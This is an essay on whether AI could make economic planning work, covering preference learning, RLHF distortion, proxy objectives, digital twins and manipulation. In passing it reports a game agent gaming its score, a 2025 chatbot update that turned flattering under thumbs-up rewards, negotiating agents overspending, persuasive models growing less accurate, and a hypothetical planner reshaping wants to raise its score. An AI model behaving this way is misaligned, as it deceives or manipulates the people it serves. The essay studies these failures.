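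When there isn't enough power for everyone, somebody has to decide what a blackout costs. Texas regulators had capped the price of electricity at $9,000 per MWh. When millions of homes lost power during the winter storm of February 2021, the regulators ordered the price to stay at the cap for days. They later lowered the cap to $5,000. A 2024 survey for the Texas grid operator put the average cost of a blackout to customers at about $35,000 per MWh. The rotating blackouts couldn't take account of differences between customers, because they cut off whole neighbourhoods, including people who would have paid a lot to stay warm and others who were away.

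Pirrong's main argument against AI planning is that if a machine allocated everything, the transactions that reveal people's preferences and costs would never happen. Grid operators avoid this problem by asking sellers for new offers every day and paying them based on those offers. This supports his view that bids are necessary, but it also shows that a central optimiser can use them. The sellers have money at stake, though, and many are private companies, so the grids don't show that operators would get the same offers if the state owned every power station.

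### Asking once and asking every day

| System | Source of the values | How often they change |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's list | One telephone survey, then commissioners' judgement | The commission revised the list every two years, but removed the survey |
| American lungs | Comparison exercises, the old rules and a committee | When the OPTN changes its policy |
| British livers | A five-year horizon chosen by the scheme's designers | Not since 2018 |
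| Food banks | Bids for food; a central formula for need | Bids twice a day; the formula rarely |
| Electricity | Offers and some bids; a maximum price set by regulators | Offers and bids daily; the maximum every few years |

The two systems that collect bids could adapt to changes that nobody had predicted and that head office had not noticed. If a food bank receives a gift of pasta from a local factory, it bids less for pasta that afternoon. If it bids too much for potatoes, it loses some shares and has a cold room full of potatoes, so it bids less the next week.

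Even these two systems fixed some values in advance, namely those that people couldn't express by bidding. A food bank can't bid to have its clients count for more, and households in a blackout had no way to bid.

Organs would be hard to allocate by bidding. If every patient had the same number of tokens, anyone close to death would spend all of them, so the bids wouldn't show which dying patient had most to gain. Most patients also need only one transplant, so they can't learn from a bad bid. Bidding with money would favour the rich, and American and British law forbids buying and selling organs. So somebody has to choose in advance the weights used to allocate them.

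But they can still monitor the effects of the weights. The OPTN counted lung transplants by blood type and corrected its score within six months. That worked because hardly anyone wanted type O patients to do worse, so the data were enough to show that something was wrong. British data also showed quite clearly that livers were shifting towards older patients, but people disagreed about whether that was a fault.

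## Can a machine learn the objective by watching or asking people?

Food banks and power companies can show an optimiser what they want by bidding, but nobody bids on how a car should merge into traffic or how a chatbot should answer a question. Engineers often make mistakes when they write such objectives by hand. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to get a high score got one by going in circles and crashing, and never finished the course. Researchers have therefore tried to make machines learn the objective from people, by watching what they do or asking them to compare results. "Utility" here means preference, except in the theorems about proxy objectives, where it can mean anything the designer cares about.

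### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what somebody did and a model of what each action leads to, then looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000. The method resembles revealed preference theory, but it covers sequences of actions, in which people may do something dull now for the sake of something later.

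A learned reward can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. A machine that copies a driver can handle only roads like the ones it has seen. If it has instead learned that the driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anybody, it can plan a new route.

Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters then no action is a mistake. For the same reason, revealed preference theory had to assume that more is better. Most later methods assume that people are noisily rather than perfectly rational, and choose according to the formula from discrete choice experiments, with *β* times an action's value in place of an option's points. If one route is worth 1 point more than another and *β* is 1, a driver takes it 73 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, someone with no preferences would choose at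 random, so a driver who nearly always takes the same route must care about something.

Many different rewards can still explain the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. If the machine adds to the reward the potential of the situation a person enters and subtracts that of the one they leave, the person's best course of action stays the same.

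Suppose a woman walks from home to the high street and on to a shop, and reaching the shop is worth 10 to her. A machine might infer that setting off is worth 4, going on to the shop is worth 6 and turning back costs 4. Under either reward, the whole trip is worth 10 and setting off and coming straight home is worth nothing, so she would behave the same. Then roadworks close the high street, and anyone who sets off ends up back home. A robot with the second reward would set off repeatedly, collecting 4 points each time.

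The machine could avoid this error by watching what she does during the roadworks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if a machine sees people act in environments where the same actions have different enough results, the reward it learns will carry over to new environments, even if it never identifies the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also looks for an approximate reward, one under which players would respond to each other in roughly the same way, but finds that watching a single fixed pair of strategies is not always enough to find one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's way of acting stays fixed, and tries to infer what people want while they are still learning how to get it.

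### Wants and mistakes

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help a machine decide which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a way of choosing, which includes all the person's biases. Several such pairs fit the behaviour of Tom, the smoker who says he wants to quit but buys a pack every day.

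| What Tom wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | He picks whatever is best for him |
| To quit | He plans well but gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | He buys a pack every day whatever he wants |
| Not to smoke | He always picks whatever is worst for him |

A machine that had seen every purchase Tom will ever make couldn't rule out any of these. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person chooses. Whatever the machine does on Tom's behalf, he might have a reward function under which its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

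Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a person's reward and how they choose. Running such a program reproduces Tom's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But the theory that he wants nothing is hardly longer than that minimum, since it only adds a line setting the reward to zero. The theory that he hates smoking and always picks the worst option is about as short as the theory that he likes smoking and picks the best, because it only reverses two signs.

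Most people would find it more sensible to say that Tom wants to quit but gives in to cravings. This explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when cravings distort his judgement and by how much. People disagree about this, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which that explanation is a single character.

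An engineer would soon notice if a machine inferred that Tom wanted nothing, but could much more easily miss a machine wrongly inferring that he wants to smoke. The usual assumption that people's mistakes are random noise leads to this error, because random mistakes wouldn't make him smoke every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

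*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one candidate, which is to assume that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. A machine would then give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, so Tom's nicotine patches might count for more than his evening cigarettes. This seems sensible, but someone who thinks Tom's evening choices show what he really values would reject it.

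In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no model of human behaviour will be free of error outside very narrow settings. They therefore ask which errors a method can tolerate before it draws false conclusions about the reward. They cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones.

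### Pooling people's ratings

Developers of chatbots mostly ask people instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, by adjusting the scores until the observed ratings are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

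This is the noisy driver's formula with *β* set to 1. Finally, they tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

The formula assumes that all the ratings come from one person with one set of preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40 per cent gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. But the average user gains 0.6 from A and 4 from B, and collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

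The averages are valid only if one person's gain of 10 is ten times as large as another's gain of 1. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people, or who thinks everyone should have one vote, will see nothing wrong with choosing A.

If people hesitate, their ratings carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gains as the scores. Someone who gains 1 from A picks it 73 per cent of the time, while someone who gains 10 from B almost always picks B. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours B. But if everyone is twice as decisive, A wins 53 per cent and the reward model wrongly favours A again.

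Gölz and colleagues worked out how bad this can get. They put each person's utility for an answer between 0 and 1 and let *β* measure how decisive people are. A method's distortion is the best average utility anyone could have achieved divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They proved that if each user rates only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

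(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*)

With *β* at 10, this is about 5. An example with 21 users shows where the loss comes from. One user gains 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 20 each gain 0.01 from every answer except A. Each of these 20 picks A over a rival 47.5 per cent of the time, which gives A 9.5 votes on average, and the remaining user almost always picks A. A therefore gets about 10.5 of the 21 votes against any rival, and the rivals also tie with each other. Because every comparison splits about evenly on average, the ratings can't be used to identify A as the best answer, although it is worth 1 to the group and each rival only 0.2.

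Having every user rate several pairs could help, because an analyst might then notice that one user always chose A. The standard method discards that information because it pools the ratings without regard to who gave them.

| Method | Distortion if the chatbot can give any answer | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Between about *β* and *β*²/4 | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
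| Nash learning | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |

The figures are approximations for large *β*. Nash learning uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. It matches the best possible guarantee, but it would still choose A in the 60–40 example with decisive users.

The exponential losses arise when raters mostly see answers that the chatbot rarely gives. Let *β* be 10 again, and suppose 999 users in 1,000 gain 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while the last user gains 1 from B and nothing from the others. Nearly all the ratings compare A or B with C, and C nearly always wins. B loses slightly less often than A because the last user prefers it to C, so B gets a higher score. If the original model hardly ever wrote anything like C, tuning can only shift the chatbot between A and B. It shifts the chatbot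 to B, which gives the average user about a hundredth as much as A. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the losses can be when the rated answers match the ones the original model gives.

A good average can also hide poor results for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines the question for separate groups of users.

### Clicks and thumbs

Rating answers takes effort, so platforms often learn from what users already do. In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts Twitter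 would have shown each user and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of the posts in random order.

| Twitter's ranking compared with newest posts first | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
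| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political posts like this | −0.18 |

Experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. But judged by what users said, it was barely better than showing the newest posts first, and it was worse for politics.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on stated preferences by keeping the ten posts each user most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had seen. These posts were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without users seeing more from their own side. That may be an improvement, but it was the researchers who chose to favour civility.

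The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study compared the rankings at only one point in time. The simulation could choose only from posts already on the two lists, and Twitter had picked about half of those for engagement. With a larger pool of posts, users might have welcomed polite ones from the other side.

Asking users to rate answers doesn't necessarily fix this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, but they can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers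 had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trials with a small share of users had produced good results.

### What a proxy leaves out

Thumbs-up ratings are a proxy objective for being helpful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the proxy is a score that counts only some of the things people care about. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

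Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the machine shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The machine's own score is still rising, so it continues until the four reach about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the same thing happens to omitted attributes quite generally. Their proof assumes that every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, that the proxy always rises with the attributes it counts, and that optimisation settles at some point. Every omitted attribute then ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could cut it further and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy counts. For example, a workshop that scores only towels ends up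 making 50 towels and no nappies.

That needn't be a bad result, since 50 towels is the best plan if a towel is worth three nappies. Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising a proxy does end badly. For every level of utility, the set of affordable states of the world that are at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction leads to something unaffordable or worse than that level. Provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can, if optimised, push utility below any level you name.

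In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the argument relies too heavily on the proviso. In his example, utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. This satisfies the condition. If both start at 2 and a machine maximises happiness alone, happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to 0. Utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because happiness gains more than the 2 that beauty loses. Neth also points out that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

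He proposes a different condition, that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. This holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, and maximising happiness then lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, which follows almost immediately once we know that the machine will drive beauty to zero and that any world without beauty is worse than ours. We have to judge case by case whether the condition holds, and for nappies it probably does.

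These theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon the harm begins. Chatbot developers stop tuning long before that point, and keeping the chatbot close to the original model also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could keep changing the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that this requires measuring attributes that were left out because nobody could measure them. He is more hopeful about stopping as soon as things get worse, if people can tell when that happens. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days, but a decline in a community's wellbeing could take years to show.

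### Machines that stay unsure

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are, rather than pursue a fixed objective. They would treat people's behaviour as evidence about those preferences. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because an attempt to stop it is evidence that they don't want what it is doing.

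Suppose a machine that runs the workshop has a new plan, with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the users and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks a manager who always approves good plans and stops bad ones, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it should ask. If the manager is wrong one time in five, asking is worth 4, which is still better than going ahead. If the manager is wrong two times in five, asking is worth 2, the same as going ahead.

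A machine that was certain of its plan wouldn't gain from asking either, so the proposal works only while the machine remains unsure. It also needs a model of how people's decisions relate to their preferences, which brings back the problem with Tom. If the machine treats mistakes as random noise, every pack he buys makes it more confident that he wants to smoke and gives it less reason to ask him. Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects people only from errors that the machine considers possible.

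### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target because they change, depend on the context and sometimes don't rank the options at all. They would rather have each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. If Tom asked for cigarettes, the assistant might mention his plan to quit and then respect his decision.

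They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this, since they usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would enjoy. If 60 per cent of raters then think answer A is more accurate, they disagree with the others about a fact, and the ratings don't hide anyone's gain of 10. But a majority can share a blind spot, for instance about insults aimed at a minority.

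Standards can also overrule what most people want. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories. Pooled ratings would favour building it, but a standard could let the copyright holders veto it.

Developers can put such standards in writing. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the revisions. Outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles much more easily than a million ratings. Someone still has to interpret the principles, though, and Tan and colleagues noted in 2024 that even strong language models struggled to match human judgement on subtle moral questions.

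Role-based standards work best when a system serves one person at a time and can leave hard choices to that person. But the workshop's machine has to choose one plan for everybody. The households might agree that nobody should go without nappies, which would give the machine a constraint such as making at least 20. The machine would still need a value for *w* to choose among the plans that meet this constraint.

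## Could AI supply the missing information?

A language model given enough information about the workshop's users might be able to predict *w*. Martin Sandbu, European economics commentator at the Financial Times, argued in August 2026 that AI could finally make a planned economy workable. INDEP, a network of supporters of democratic planning, includes an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Streetwise Professor quotes the central claim, that AI could predict who wants, needs or can produce what "better than market prices could ever summarise".

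If Sandbu is right, premise 6 fails, because a planner could learn enough about what people value. Predictions could improve on prices in some ways. A price barely reflects the needs of a household that can offer only 2 for a nappy, and clean air has no price at all. A good enough model could in principle estimate both that household's needs and the value people place on clean air.

### When headquarters knows what the café knows

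*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most detailed economic case for centralisation. One of its examples concerns who should own the shops and ovens in a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. If a manager owns her oven, she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could earn something from that knowledge without the chain. In the paper's version of Hayek's argument, she should own the oven if nobody else can acquire her knowledge, because the oven is useless to headquarters without her.

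AI changes the answer in two ways. It can turn the manager's know-how into data that headquarters can store and copy, and it allows headquarters to keep track of more cafés at once. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more in the model if

gain from coordination > 1 + 3 × local autonomy

The gain from coordination is the factor by which the return on a manager's effort increases when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without headquarters. If that share is half, central ownership is better whenever the gain from coordination exceeds 2.5. A similar condition applies to larger chains. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 of 100 similar cafés, the gain must exceed about 7.6. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the gain only has to exceed about 1.5.

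Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that human preferences are a kind of knowledge that machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly" and that predictions work less well for people with very unusual tastes. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves.

For a planner, a bigger limitation is that the model takes the value of output as given. Local tastes matter to the chain because they affect its revenue. A headquarters with all its managers' knowledge could sell more coffee, but it still wouldn't know whether the city needs another café more than another clinic.

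Some opponents also focus on production. The AI company Thinking Machines argued in July 2026 that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and private (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek). This is an argument against premise 4, that a planner can find out the facts of production, and it would hold even if everyone agreed about what to make.

### Would the planner destroy its own evidence?

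Pirrong's main objection to Sandbu is that an AI can't learn from transactions it has replaced. He also doubts that purchases reveal some of the most basic preferences, such as how much someone values free time compared with more goods, a preference that may change from day to day.

A planner could answer the first point by keeping a small market. Suppose it serves ten million households and each month picks 2,000 at random to shop with tokens at varying prices. If 60 per cent of these households buy a towel at a given price, the share for the whole population is probably within about 2 percentage points of that figure. The planner could study how people value free time the same way, by offering them extra shifts at different rates of pay.

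This would work well for ordinary goods that most people buy, but badly for rare ones. If each of the 2,000 households bought 300 different products, they would make 600,000 purchases in total, so at least 95 per cent of the Soviet economy's 12 million products would not sell at all. Many of those are products that households never buy anyway, such as ball bearings. A monthly trial would also miss changes within the month, such as a food bank receiving a load of pasta this morning. And as with TikTok, a few households shopping on their own can't show what a product is worth when everybody has it.

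The planner also has to decide who gets what. Suppose 50 of 100 households want a towel and 50 want a nappy. The planner could learn from a trial to make 50 of each, but if it then delivered them at random, about half the households would get the wrong thing. Letting people collect what they want from a shop avoids this, and the shop's sales provide new data every day. So Pirrong's argument is strong against a planner that delivers goods without asking, but much weaker against one that keeps shops and uses AI to interpret the sales.

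### Wants that don't exist yet

Cosmos Institute makes a different objection, that people don't have fixed utility functions, because taking part in exchange changes what they want. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension investor, gives the iPhone as an example. Consumers weren't asking for one in 2006, and the demand became clear only after Apple had made it. The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* makes a related complaint about Benanav's investment boards. Firms in his scheme can learn about trade-offs between values already identified, but the scheme makes no provision for values that people discover during production.

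But Apple couldn't see the future either, and it risked its own money on a guess. APG accepts that an AI could experiment too, but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failed ideas to try again. In a market, many investors decide this separately, so an idea that most of them reject can still find a backer. A planner that ranked proposals by predicted demand would probably have rejected the Walkman, as Sony's market research suggested it should. To avoid such mistakes, a planner would need to set aside money for projects that its model scores badly, and let people outside the planning office choose some of them.

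### Replicas of real people

Researchers have tested how well language models can predict what a particular person will say or do. They give a model information about someone, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Many call a model used this way a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the long-running American General Social Survey and played five games in which they divided or risked real money. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants.

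| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the money games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model given age, sex, party and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| No model: everyone's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| No model: the same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

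The survey result is impressive, since people repeated their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. But the games are closer to what a planner needs, because they involve giving up money for other people. In the games, the interviews didn't improve the model's predictions, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have worked as well. The model tended to predict that people would act more like money-maximisers than they did.

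Digital twins do worse on unfamiliar topics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had each already answered more than 500 questions. They scored the twins' answers by closeness to the person's, so a 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

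The full twins predicted who would score higher than whom somewhat better than the demographic versions did, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15 (1 would be perfect). Their average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that a planner could expect roughly the same accuracy from asking ten people.

A newer study got better results from existing records. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 questions the models hadn't been given. Their best twins scored 78.8 per cent for closeness, and the best correlation was 0.59. The test questions came from the same panel as the information about each person, which probably made them easier to predict than the questions in Peng and colleagues' new studies.

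The models add less for whole groups, because simple methods already do well there. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution of answers. The figure was 5.1 per cent for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 per cent for using the national figures.

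Twins can also get the average right while predicting almost nothing about individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 experiments from an existing set of twins. In one, describing the same choice differently shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Yet within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Even at the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins would have helped no more than adding about 7 per cent more human participants.

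Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about political parties, where knowing someone's party should help. The newer models improved some results but didn't reliably let researchers survey fewer people. Combining twins with a small human sample can correct their average error, but it can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. A planner with good twins and a monthly trial might therefore know how many towels to make but have little idea who wants them.

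Better models may well close much of this gap, but even a perfect twin would reproduce the flaws in people's answers. Twins of the shoppers in Georgia would offer hardly more money to save a hundred times as many birds, and Tom's twin would say he wants to quit smoking and then buy cigarettes.

### Proxies that ask questions

Language models can also help people describe what they want. The Wharton student whose wish for daily classes didn't fit the school's form could write it in a sentence.

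In 2025 David Huang and colleagues built an auction proxy that talks to each bidder in ordinary language and turns the answers into values for bundles. With simulated bidders, it reached a nearly efficient allocation using about a fifth of the questions that an older learning method needed. The same year, Soumalias and colleagues tried a system for timetables in which a student describes her preferences once and a language model then answers the detailed comparisons for her. In simulations, this raised the efficiency of the allocation by up to 20 per cent.

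These results bear directly on premise 6. The worst-case communication bounds still hold, but people whose preferences follow a short rule may now be able to state the rule in their own words. The evidence is weaker because the bidders and students were simulated, and real people forget things, change their minds and may not know the rule themselves.

Some agents go further and bargain for their owners. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers, and found that some got much better deals than others. Some also overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable offers. Suppose Ann would pay up to 7 for a sewing machine and the seller would accept 5. With a good agent she might pay 5.20, and with a poor one 6.80. She gets the machine either way, but the price partly reflects whose software was better. An agent also has to know her limit to bargain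 well, and if the seller finds it out, she may pay the full 7.

### Changing people to fit the plan

A system that predicts what people want can often influence it too. In a summary published in INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026), the sociologist Olessia Kirtchik describes predictive AI as a way both to understand behaviour and to act on it.

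Suppose *w* is 1.5, so the workshop's best plan is 33.3 towels and 33.3 nappies, which scores 83.3. If the machine also writes the advertisements, it could persuade parents that a towel is worth four nappies. The best plan is then 50 towels, which scores 200. The score more than doubles, although the workshop makes fewer things and some babies have no nappies. All the machine's predictions could still be accurate.

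Language models can change people's opinions. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, about 77,000 people in Britain talked to models about political issues. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing which household products people want may be easier or harder than changing their politics.

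In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines how manipulation would affect the second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics. The theorem says that, under certain assumptions, a government can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Perrier lists seven conditions that the usual proof would also need in an economy with superintelligent agents.

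One assumption is that nobody manipulates people's preferences between the transfer of money and the trade. Suppose a towel costs 6 and a nappy 4, and the government gives a parent 10, expecting her to buy one of each. Before she shops, a chatbot convinces her that towels are unhygienic. She buys two nappies, and the towel the workshop made for her stays on the shelf. The prices and transfers were right for what she wanted before the conversation, but they no longer lead to the intended allocation.

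Perrier's condition allows changes of mind that come from public information or a person's own "admissible learning", and changes that leave the intended purchase as the best one she can afford. But somebody has to decide what counts as admissible. If the chatbot had correctly told her that those towels contained a harmful dye, most people would want her to change her mind, even though it would upset the plan in the same way.

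Another condition concerns autonomy, because some rights may be impossible to replace with any amount of goods. If Ann would accept no number of towels in exchange for the right to refuse a job that a machine chose for her, then prices and payments can't make up for losing that right, and the law has to protect it directly. In an optimisation problem, such a right would be a constraint.

Perrier's theorem is about markets, and the usual proof needs its conditions, but they don't guarantee a good result. A planner that acts on predicted wants has more reason to worry about manipulation, because people may never get the chance to refuse what it chose in a shop. It could at least measure its influence by sending no recommendations or advertisements to a random tenth of households. If the other households came to want very different things from this group, the planner would know that it had changed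 what they wanted, but not whether the change was for the better.

### Acting for the algorithm

People also change their behaviour when they know that a system is learning from it. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time, shortly before flights landed. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched the apps back on.

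Predictions are especially easy to influence when they are based on signals people can produce for free. If a planner allocated towels partly according to what people search for online, a family could search for towels every evening. Once enough families did this, searches would be a poor guide to who needed towels. The planner could rely more on purchases, which are harder to fake, but it would then again depend on a shop to learn what people want.

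### How much would the machine have to know?

More personal information usually makes predictions more accurate, but with diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, leaving about 24 minutes, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Demographic facts alone gave 60.4 per cent, so the shortened interviews kept about three quarters of the full interviews' improvement over demographics. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that the last quarter of their information about each person added relatively little.

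This is fairly reassuring for common opinions, but a planner can't infer unusual needs from what similar people want. A parent who needs a special nappy for a baby with a rare skin condition has to reveal the condition, or the planner has to discover it by watching closely. The American Voices Project interview, which Park and colleagues used, asked people about their life stories and experiences of arrest in their families. Their participants agreed to this and were paid $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. People whose housing or medicine depended on the result would be much less free to refuse.

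Many people might also prefer slightly worse predictions to being watched. A planner meant to respect people's preferences would have to count this preference too, and it can't find out how strong the preference is by collecting everyone's data first.

### Predicting or asking

An AI that predicts Ann wants a towel can send her one, or it can ask her. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a survey system that does both. A digital twin answers for a person when the model is more than 75 per cent confident in its answer, and otherwise the system asks the person. The twins answered 51.1 per cent of questions, and their answers were off by an average of 0.97 on a scale from 1 to 7. That may be good enough for a survey about habits, but not for choosing someone's job or medical treatment. The confidence threshold should therefore be higher when a mistake would do more harm.

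Asking also lets people learn something before they answer. Cosmos Institute retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then notices that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made at home. Cosmos Institute takes the story to show that having information isn't the same as being alert to its use, and that alertness is hard to program. But if she had described her problem to a language model and asked how to entertain the child with things in her kitchen, it might well have suggested something similar. It wouldn't have needed a record of everything she had ever bought.

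In practice, an AI that helps people choose can come close to deciding for them. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose AI intermediaries that would represent many consumers together, judge whether a service had really benefited them, and pay the supplier accordingly. A language course would earn money for getting students to the point where they could hold a conversation, rather than for keeping them subscribed. Cosmos Institute objects that the intermediary would have to turn each person's idea of a good life into measurable criteria, and that most people would never inspect those criteria.

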